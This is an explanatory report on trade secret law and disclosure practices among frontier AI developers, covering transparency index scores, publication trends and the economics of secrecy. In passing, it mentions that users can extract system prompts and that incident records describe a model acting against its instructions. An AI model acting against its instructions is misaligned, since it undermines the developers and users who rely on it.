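# Trade secrecy and disclosure in frontier AI development: effects on competition, innovation and safety oversight

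## What trade secret law protects in AI

In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have many such secrets, including their models' parameters and the data and methods used to build them. Defenders of trade secrecy argue that nobody would fund costly research if rivals could copy it immediately. Critics answer that secrecy shuts out competitors, makes researchers repeat each other's work and keeps outsiders from checking how dangerous the systems are.

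Suppose a frontier developer finds a better way to filter training data. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and a good part of that web text is worthless. The developer's researchers write a program that scores each page and removes the bad ones more accurately than any filter they know of. A model trained on the remaining text reaches the same ability with less computing. The developer can publish the method, which earns its researchers credit and lets every rival reduce its computing too. It can apply for a patent, which also requires publishing the method, in exchange for a right to exclude others from using it for a limited time. Or it can keep the method secret and continue using it.

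### The legal test

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects AI developers' trade secrets, which are defined in 18 U.S.C. § 1839. Almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including formulas, methods, compilations and code, but it must meet certain conditions. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, the information must first be actually secret, meaning that it is neither generally known to people who could profit from it nor easy for them to discover by proper means. Those people are the developer's rivals, so a filter that every machine learning engineer uses is not secret, even if few members of the public have heard of it.

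A developer can share the filter with employees and contractors who owe it a duty of confidence without losing secrecy, but telling someone who owes no such duty can end that secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a federal court dismissed a ChatGPT user's trade secret claims because the user had voluntarily disclosed the supposed secrets to OpenAI while using the chatbot to create them.

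The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, reports in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that courts defer heavily to technical precautions, such as compiled code and password logins, and to contracts that restrict what users may do. But some courts have held that a company loses protection when it releases software features in plain view of the user without a confidentiality provision. Restricting access to the filter's code and having staff sign confidentiality agreements would probably be enough.

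The last requirement is that the information derive "independent economic value, actual or potential" from the fact that others lack it. The filter meets this requirement if it saves computing that rivals still have to pay for, but not if it works no better than published filters.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets much the same conditions: secrecy, commercial value because of the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. Two details of its wording matter for AI. Information counts as secret if people in the field do not know it "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a new combination of familiar parts can qualify. And according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, information has commercial value if a leak would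 probably damage the holder's technical potential, financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. The recitals also exclude trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means in the US statute include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage. A company that obtains a secret indirectly is also liable if it knew or had reason to know that the information came from someone who stole it or had a duty to keep it confidential. A US court can order the wrongdoer to stop and to pay for the owner's loss and its own unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

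Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful in both the US and the EU. A rival whose own researchers discover the same information owes the first developer nothing and may even publish it. According to the recitals of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, the law deliberately creates no exclusive right to the information itself, in the interest of innovation and competition. Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it was made, and EU law allows it for anything on public sale, although a contract can forbid it. How far that freedom extends to AI models is unsettled. The hard case is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Hrdy wrote in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025) that courts might treat distillation as a breach of the terms of use and might also treat it as misappropriation.

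Protection ends once the information is public, even if a thief published it. The developer can still sue the thief. But under the Directive, a court order against a company stops being enforceable once the secret becomes public through no fault of that company, so a rival that had no part in the leak can read the filter's code online and use it.

### Why developers often prefer secrecy to patents

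A patent would protect the filter even against rivals who invent it independently, which no trade secret can do. In exchange, the owner must accept a published description and a fixed term, generally twenty years from filing. Hrdy, who surveyed the field in *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explains on the Written Description blog why secrecy is, on balance, preferable to patenting for algorithms, training data, architecture and weights. The main reason is that a company that runs its models on its own servers can easily keep these things hidden, whereas a patent application may become public after only 18 months. A patent on a method that is hidden well enough to count as a trade secret is also hard to enforce, because its owner will have trouble noticing when a rival infringes it.

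Software patents are harder to get in the United States because abstract ideas cannot be patented. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, applied that rule to machine learning for the first time. According to Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the court struck down patents that only applied generic machine learning to new kinds of data.

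Patent eligibility has since become somewhat easier to establish. In September 2025 a review panel at the US patent office (USPTO) withdrew an eligibility rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*. In November the office made the decision binding on its own judges, and it later added the decision to the examiners' manual. The application covers a way of training a machine learning model, and Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI Related Inventions* names the applicant as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. So frontier developers do sometimes seek patents on training methods, and Hrdy's point about eligibility, made a few weeks before the decision became binding, is now weaker. Still, the case seems unlikely to encourage patenting. DeepMind filed in January 2019 and was still arguing about eligibility more than six years later, and the panel left a separate rejection for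 obviousness in place. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* adds that training happens in private, where a patent owner cannot watch for infringement.

AI systems now produce some inventions themselves, which also favours secrecy. US patent law requires a human inventor. Trade secret law has no such rule, as Hrdy notes, so a filter that a model devised with no human contribution could be a trade secret but could not be patented. It is less clear who would own it. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Sprankling treats ownership as an open question, along with whether such information should qualify for trade secret protection.

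### Weights, data, methods and records

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of a closed model fit the legal test for a trade secret about as well as anything can, because the developer keeps them on guarded servers, shows users only the outputs, and has spent heavily to produce them. Even so, Hrdy says only that weights are "potentially" trade secrets, and cites the companies' own conduct as evidence that they regard them that way. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of a model it calls open source and withheld those of its other ChatGPT models. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up the trade secret in those weights but keeps any secrets that remain in the data and the training method.

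The documents in a training dataset are often public, but the developer's selection of them is not. The developer decides which sources to include, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix web text, code, books and other material. The US definition of a trade secret covers compilations and the European one covers configurations of known parts, so the mixture can qualify even if every page in it is public. The filter can qualify too. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* counts training datasets and protocols among a developer's "crown jewels", alongside weights and system prompts.

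Training methods qualify as trade secrets at first, but that protection is easier to lose. Rivals working on the same problems may independently discover the same method, and the law lets researchers who change employers take their general skills with them. A company that sues must also specify what was secret, and Baake finds in *The Goldilocks Problem* that claims over AI models often fail on this requirement. The description has to be general enough for a lay person to understand and detailed enough to separate the secret from what specialists already know. AI makes this harder because designers may not fully understand how their own system works. Villasenor argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency* that they should still be able to hold the algorithm as a trade secret, but that to sue they must be able to get enough information to describe it.

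System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, have a weaker claim to trade secret protection because users can sometimes get a model to repeat them. Hrdy, writing about one such dispute in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), asks how many prompts it took to extract the text and whether the text was valuable enough to give anyone an advantage.

Hrdy's lists of protectable information do not include compute figures, evaluation results or incident records, so any claim that these are trade secrets has to rest on the wording of the definition. Compute figures show how much calculation went into training a model, and often how many chips and how much money. They are "financial" and "business" information on any reading. A rival could use them to judge how much of a model's strength came from scale and what it would cost to catch up, so they have some value even though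 they reveal no method. The trade secret claim looks reasonable while a model is still in training, but it weakens after release as outsiders make their own estimates.

Evaluation results are a developer's measurements of what a model can do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Once the model is on sale, anyone can run public tests on it, so those scores are readily ascertainable. Outsiders cannot obtain scores this way for unreleased models or for versions without safeguards. A rival could use early scores to judge how close the next product is and where it is weak, so they probably meet the value requirement. A finding that a model is dangerous is less obviously useful to a competitor.

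Incident records raise the same problem more sharply. These are internal accounts of failures, such as a security breach or a model that acted against its instructions. Part of such a record may be real know-how, because a rival who read it could avoid the same mistake. The rest may be valuable to the developer only because publication would be embarrassing. The US definition looks to people who could profit from disclosing or using the information, and sparing a company criticism probably does not count as value of that kind. The European recital is easier to satisfy because it refers to harm to business or financial interests. But it also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and the Directive protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the public interest. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan argue in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* that the defect is general, because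 a law meant to reward the creation of valuable information also lets firms keep journalists and watchdogs from learning of dangerous or wrongful conduct.

### Secrecy in fact, and the reasons for it

A developer can keep an incident record secret even if the record meets none of the legal conditions for a trade secret, unless another law requires disclosure. In practice, secrecy depends on secure servers and on people not sharing what they know. Trade secret law adds a legal claim against those who break that secrecy. When a company declines to publish something because it is a trade secret, it may mean only that it has decided not to publish, and no court will have checked whether the information qualifies.

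Legal protection does not give companies a right to withhold trade secrets from the state. The Directive leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. Margoni and King (2026) describe trade secrecy under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, as a conditional entitlement that is open to review. In the United States, a company might challenge a disclosure law with a takings claim, which alleges that the government has taken private property without compensation.

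Terms of use for closed models commonly forbid reverse engineering. According to Rutgers Law's summary, Hrdy argues that developers will combine such contract terms with trade secret law to stop outsiders, including governments, from learning how the models work. However, Hrdy doubts that courts will interpret a non-negotiated, mass-market contract as placing every user under a duty of confidence.

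Developers withhold information to keep a commercial advantage, to guard against theft, or to prevent misuse. They keep the filter secret purely for commercial advantage. They keep the layout of the network that holds the weights secret for security, because it would help a thief a great deal but a competitor very little. They withhold a tested recipe for getting past a model's safeguards to prevent misuse. All three motives apply to the weights of a leading model, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one was decisive.

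The motives for secrecy differ in whom they exclude. Commercial advantage is a reason to withhold information from rivals, but little reason to withhold it from a regulator that keeps it confidential. This motive also weakens as rivals catch up. Fear of misuse need not weaken, but it may still allow a developer to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. Security is a reason to withhold information even from a trustworthy recipient, because every extra copy could be stolen. The legal test for a trade secret depends on economic value, so a developer may have an excellent reason to withhold a recipe for misuse but a poor trade secret claim over it.

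### From full secrecy to public disclosure

Full secrecy, where nobody outside the company knows the information, is one end of a range. The next step is confidential disclosure, in which the company releases information to a named recipient, such as a regulator or an auditor, who must not pass it on. The trade secret survives because the recipient owes a duty of confidence. According to Hrdy, OpenAI's business licences contain mutual promises of confidentiality but its ordinary ChatGPT terms do not, so the same text typed into the same model could remain a secret for a business customer but not for an ordinary ChatGPT user. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes the duty on regulators. They must protect the confidential information they receive, provided that doing so does not hinder enforcement, though a contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the provision creates a structural imbalance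 in practice.

Public disclosure, which makes information available to anyone, including rivals, also comes in degrees. A developer can publish a summary, a document with some passages redacted, or, at the most open end, a complete research paper or a downloadable model. Levine, in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, argues that disclosure about AI need not expose a system's inner workings and can provide an intermediate level of transparency. The weakness of redaction lies in who decides what to remove. Hattingh, in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), warns that developers may invoke trade secrets to escape new American rules on publishing their safety protocols. A developer can disclose more at any time, but it cannot make published information secret again.

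## How much frontier developers disclose

Frontier developers publish a good deal about what their models can do but much less about how they built them. They used to publish both. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The paper described each layer, named the training data, listed the settings and reported that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia chips. The researchers also released code. Any rival could use this information to build a transformer, and OpenAI had done so a year later.

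OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020. It did not release the weights of its GPT-3 model, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that the model had 175 billion weights, also called parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also gave the training compute and the shares of web pages, books and Wikipedia in the training data.

That changed with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023. The report covers exam results, benchmarks and safety tests at length, but leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also wrote that it planned to share more of these details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific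 value of openness.

Google went on publishing for longer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made internal approval harder to get. Outsiders cannot tell how many papers the rules have delayed or stopped. Google's experience with the transformer may be part of the reason for them. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, treats the 2017 paper that introduced the design as a cautionary example in a *Science* news story, reprinted at length in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Google patented parts of the design, but Abdalla doubts that anybody pays for it.

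### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other American universities has produced three times since 2023, is the broadest measure of what developers publish. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and compute, 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release. For example, a company earns the point for training compute if it states the figure to one significant digit.

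*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on how transparent they are. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on each of the index's indicators, and seven agreed. For six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every answer separately, agreeing in 89% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its provisional score or disclose more, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during this review.

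The Index scores only public disclosure. A company earns no points for information it gives a regulator or auditor in confidence, although it can earn a point for announcing that such an arrangement exists. All indicators count equally, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as much as disclosing the amount of compute used in training.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the Index's highest score so far, and xAI and the image-model company Midjourney shared that year's lowest score, 14. The table shows nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with a dash where the team did not score a company.

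| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

The overall average overstates how much frontier developers disclose. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not train the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI averaged 34.

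The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects society. They earned 15% of the available points on the basic properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% on compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. Only IBM and Writer stated how much compute their final training run took. Wan and colleagues report that developers were most opaque about compute for the models that probably used the most of it, according to estimates by the research group Epoch.

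Companies were more forthcoming about tests. Twelve of the 13 published results on their models' abilities, which also help to sell the product. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Companies also disclosed little about usage. Anthropic is a partial exception, having published an analysis of what people do with its Claude models, based on a million conversations.

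Developers that release a model's weights do not necessarily disclose much else. The five developers with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones on average, mostly because they disclosed more about data and compute. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that lead. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which had far more influence on open-weight AI in 2025, all scored in the bottom half.

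### How much of the fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four members of the Index team, treats the drop from 58 as a decline in openness, though it acknowledges that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in 2025. Openness probably did decline, but the size of the drop is misleading because the team changed both the questions and the set of companies it assessed.

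Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones, often with a stricter standard. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged about 22.

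Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average score fell by five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost an average of about 14. Most of the nine scored lower in 2025, but the test was also harder that year.

Scores also depend on who prepares the report. Companies that prepare their own score about twice as high as those whose reports the index team compiles, partly because they can add facts that no outsider would find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of Mistral's 37-point fall may reflect that change. Company reports also inflated the earlier rise in scores. The team first invited companies to submit them in 2024, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies have clearly become less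 willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted submitted reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025.

Firmer evidence of a retreat comes from particular facts that a company once published and now withholds. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and gave figures for compute, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these for its 2025 model.
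- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. It also wrote much less about how it enforces its usage policies for the o3 model than it had for GPT-4.
- Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of forbidden behaviours like the one it had published for Llama 2.
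- Mistral's flagship was an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

OpenAI concealed little by not mentioning Azure, since Microsoft's role was already public knowledge. The missing Llama 4 report is a larger loss, because developers normally explain their training methods in a technical report. Each comparison involves two different models, and a company may have more to protect in the newer one.

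The scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and companies may have changed their practices since. No later edition of the Index seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### The reasons companies give

Some companies explained why they withheld information, and Google gave the most detailed explanation. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answers for its Gemini 2.5 model. Google declined to state its training compute because the number, together with the parameter count, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It added that attackers could use the same figures, and concluded that "the risk of disclosure of trade secrets" outweighs the benefit.

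Google's argument depends on combining figures, and simple arithmetic supports it. For a standard language model, the number of calculations in training is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-3 fit this rule. Six times 175 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is 3.15 × 10²³ calculations, and OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (parameters, tokens and calculations) can estimate the third. Gemini 2.5 uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the rule would give the number in use. A rival could use such an estimate to learn how Google divided its computing between a larger model and more text, a choice that is expensive to get right by experiment, but not how Google filters its data. The trade secret claim is plausible but modest, and Google has only asserted it in a questionnaire.

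Google also withheld details of its training data on security grounds, arguing that attackers who know the sources can plant harmful material in them. It withheld the model's cost because the figure could reveal its research investments and product plans to competitors. It did not disclose energy use, citing the lack of a standard way to measure it. It gave no reason for withholding the size of the dataset.

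Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and the company was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 indicators. Such stock answers make it impossible to tell which omissions protect a real secret. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies also have motives they do not mention. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and publishing a model's risks could invite claims from customers it harms. These motives do not concern rivals, so they would not support a trade secret claim.

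Wan and colleagues also argue that market pressure cannot explain most of the secrecy, because companies under similar pressure behave so differently. The differences among large developers support this view. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet Anthropic disclosed enough on almost every indicator where OpenAI did, and on 13 more. The gap between IBM, which earned all 34 points for resources, and Mistral and Midjourney, which earned none, is weaker evidence because IBM is a poor comparison for a frontier developer. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a competitor at the frontier would gain little from learning how to build a model of that size.

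### What companies publish as research

Research papers are an older form of disclosure and easier to count. A *Science* story by Celina Zhao, reprinted by Roughly Daily, describes a July 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and colleagues. They identified 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role.

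The companies had 2,077 qualifying papers between them, but more than half of the companies had none. Together, they produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations in the set, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

The count is weak evidence about frontier developers. It leaves out Google and Meta because they are public companies, and its list of 317 unicorns must include many firms that train no leading model. The low total also can't show a retreat from publishing, since most of these firms never published. The figures are consistent with what Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science*: drug companies can publish a discovery and rely on a patent, whereas AI companies have learned that they often gain little by revealing a technical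 advance.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for acknowledgements of company funding in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with such funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be publishing more through their own channels, but caution that the decline doesn't necessarily mean these companies are less present in research. Their data end before GPT-4 and omit NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, because their database did not cover it.

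For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published at five conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. They also checked each paper for seven things that help others repeat the work, including code, open data and a description of the hardware.

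Documentation in papers with industry authors improved as their share of papers fell. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but industry papers led more often from 2018 onwards. Across all years, conferences and items, industry papers led in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a small difference that chance could explain.

Published papers can become better documented while companies disclose less overall, if companies keep their most valuable results out of conferences. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still being published may be essentially academic work, or may describe material that no longer offers a competitive edge. The study cannot confirm that companies are withholding results, because nobody can count the papers they chose not to submit.

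Both studies also measure shares of a fast-growing total. The five conferences in the second study published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Companies may well have published more papers at the end of the period than when their share peaked, so a falling share does not prove that they withdrew from publishing.

### Disclosure outside research papers

Paper counts miss most of what frontier developers now publish. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told *Science* that companies increasingly announce models and release code or data through blog posts and technical reports. The unicorn study did not track these. It would also miss system cards and model cards, which describe a model's tests, safeguards and limits, unless the company issued them as preprints. Ghosh considers where companies publish less important than whether others get enough code, data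 or weights to check the work and build on it.

Many of these documents fall short of that standard. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all publish documents about their models, but all four scored no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and components. The timing of publication also varies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 and published a document on its abilities and risks only weeks later. An AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the document "meager". According to Stanford HAI, the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments.

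Some recent releases have been more open. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time. Chinese developers have generally been more willing than American ones to release weights, partly to compete. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but withholds some of the evidence.

OpenAI made the most unusual release on 22 November 2026, when it published a record of its pretraining loss in a post entitled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI had included a similar curve in the GPT-4 report, but gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could not work out the amount. The new record covers several years of models. METR, an organisation that evaluates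 AI systems, used it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Outsiders could not have made that calculation from the models' public test scores, because those scores also depend on later training and on how long a model reasons before it answers. Rivals can learn from the same record that large gains in pretraining are possible, although they cannot tell from a loss curve which changes to the data or training method produced those gains.

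## How secrecy protects investment in research

Google and Anthropic justify withholding details of their models by citing competition. The economic argument behind this defence is that a company will not do research if it expects to capture too little of the resulting innovation's value. The share it can capture is called appropriability.

Copying a discovery costs less than making it, because the copier doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed. Once rivals sell the same thing, prices fall and the developer earns less from its discovery. A developer that foresees this will fund the research only if it expects to recover the cost before the copies arrive or in some other way.

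The argument applies only to research projects that would be profitable if kept secret but not if rivals copied them. Some projects would pay for themselves even if rivals copied them on the first day, and others would lose money however well the company guarded them. The dispute is about how many projects fall between these two groups.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

A company that wants to sell a discovery rather than use it has a further problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what the discovery is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox.

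Suppose a start-up with five employees invented the training-data filter described earlier. It cannot afford to train a frontier model, so it offers the filter to a company that can. The company's engineers want to know how the filter works before agreeing on a price. If the start-up tells them, they can write their own version. If it refuses, they have only its word that the filter works well, and will offer little.

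Trade secret law partly solves this problem. The start-up can explain the filter under a confidentiality agreement and sue if the company uses it without paying. Morten, a legal scholar, credits Mark Lemley with the more general point that trade secret law promotes disclosure by discouraging inventive companies from being even more secretive. But a confidentiality agreement helps only if the start-up can prove copying. A large developer may also refuse to sign one, because its own researchers could already be working on something similar.

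The start-up could instead run the filter on a sample of the company's data and return the cleaned text. The company could then train a small model on it and measure the improvement without seeing any code. A finished model is even easier to sell, because customers can try it online without receiving the weights. Arrow's paradox is therefore a bigger obstacle for people who sell methods than for frontier developers, which mostly sell the use of a model.

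Secrecy can also lower the price of a whole company. *Money secrets*, a study of private equity acquisitions, describes two opposing effects of stronger trade secret law. It may make the target worth more because rivals cannot easily take its secrets, but it leaves buyers knowing less about the target and its competitors, so they may offer less to compensate for the risk.

### How long a lead has to last

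An example with invented figures shows how much secrecy a developer needs. A developer spends $500 million on research for a product that will sell for 24 months. After running costs, it earns $60 million a month while no rival has the product and $10 million a month once rivals have copied it. If its lead lasts *t* months, its total earnings in millions of dollars are

60*t* + 10(24 − *t*) = 240 + 50*t*.

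With no lead, the developer earns $240 million and so loses $260 million on the project. It breaks even when 50*t* equals 260, so it should start only if it expects the lead to last at least 5.2 months.

Now suppose that the chips needed to run the product are scarce. Rivals who copy it can serve only some of the customers, so prices fall less and the developer still earns $15 million a month after copying. Its total earnings are 360 + 45*t* million dollars, and it recovers its costs with a lead of 3.1 months. If it could earn about $21 million a month after copying, it would recover them with no lead.

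A firm's need for secrecy depends on what else protects it and on how long copying takes when nothing is secret. If rivals need four months to build the product from a published description, a developer that publishes everything still has a four-month lead. Secrecy would have to add 1.2 months to that lead in the first case and nothing in the second.

If only half of such projects succeed, each success must bring in $1 billion to pay for a failure as well. The lead then has to last much longer, 15.2 months without scarce chips and 14.2 months with them. Scarce chips shorten the required lead by only a month, which suggests that the investment argument for secrecy is strongest for expensive research that often fails.

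### What companies say protects them

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey, a 1994 survey of managers of American industrial laboratories about how they kept the profits from their inventions. The researchers sent it to 3,240 research laboratories in manufacturing and received 1,478 replies, a response from 54% of the eligible laboratories. Managers estimated the share of their innovations from the previous three years for which each form of protection had been effective. The table gives the averages for about 1,100 laboratories, excluding the smallest businesses.

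| Form of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Other legal protection | 21% | 15% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because companies often use several forms of protection at once. For products, the gap between lead time and secrecy could be due to chance. For processes, secrecy clearly ranks first. In the industries closest to AI, computer makers put lead time (61%) well ahead of secrecy (44%), whereas semiconductor makers put secrecy (60%) ahead of lead time (53%). These figures come from only 25 computer and 18 semiconductor laboratories.

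Almost half of the managers cited the information that a patent application reveals as a reason for not patenting their most recent unpatented invention, and about a quarter called it the main reason. A communications equipment manufacturer also told the researchers that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap".

The survey is good evidence that companies value secrecy, but weaker evidence that research depends on it. Managers counted innovations, not money, so a form of protection that worked for one innovation in ten might still have protected most of a firm's profits. They also did not say which projects they would have dropped without secrecy. The economist Edwin Mansfield had asked that question about patents in the 1980s. Cohen and colleagues report that he found most firms in most industries would have innovated about as much without patents. Pharmaceuticals were the clear exception.

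Some of the survey's results probably apply to AI. A training method, such as the data filter, resembles a manufacturing process because the company uses it in private and customers see only the product. In the survey, secrecy protected processes better than any other method. The model itself is more exposed to copying, through distillation. The average company surveyed spent about 3% of its sales on research, and frontier developers spend a far larger share, so they have more to lose from copying.

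The ranking changed even within manufacturing. In a similar survey from 1983, secrecy ranked first or second for new products in none of the 33 industries that the researchers could compare. By 1994 it ranked first or second in 24 of them, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain the rise. Because the ranking changed so much in eleven years, it is weak evidence about a different industry three decades later.

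The survey also casts some doubt on whether leads come from secrecy. Industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on manufacturing and sales strength, while reliance on secrecy usually followed a separate pattern. This grouping is tentative because secrecy's place in it changed with the method of analysis. An AI developer's lead may likewise come from having the chips and engineers to launch first.

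### Whether stronger law produces more research

A better test is what companies did when the law changed. American states adopted a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, in different years from about 1980 onwards. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) used these differences to study research spending by US businesses between 1979 and 1998. It scored the strength of each state's law from 0 to 1 on six features, including whether merely acquiring a secret counted as misappropriation and how large punitive damages could be.

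The statute was associated with 3.2% more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. It made no significant difference for makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery. For a computer company with a $500 million research budget, the increase would be about $15 million a year. This supports the argument that secrecy protects research investment in high-technology industries, but the effect is small.

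In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that companies also patented less, with 38.6% fewer patents one year after the statute and smaller effects in later years. Companies seem to have kept some inventions secret instead of patenting them, so the extra research came with less published knowledge for others to use.

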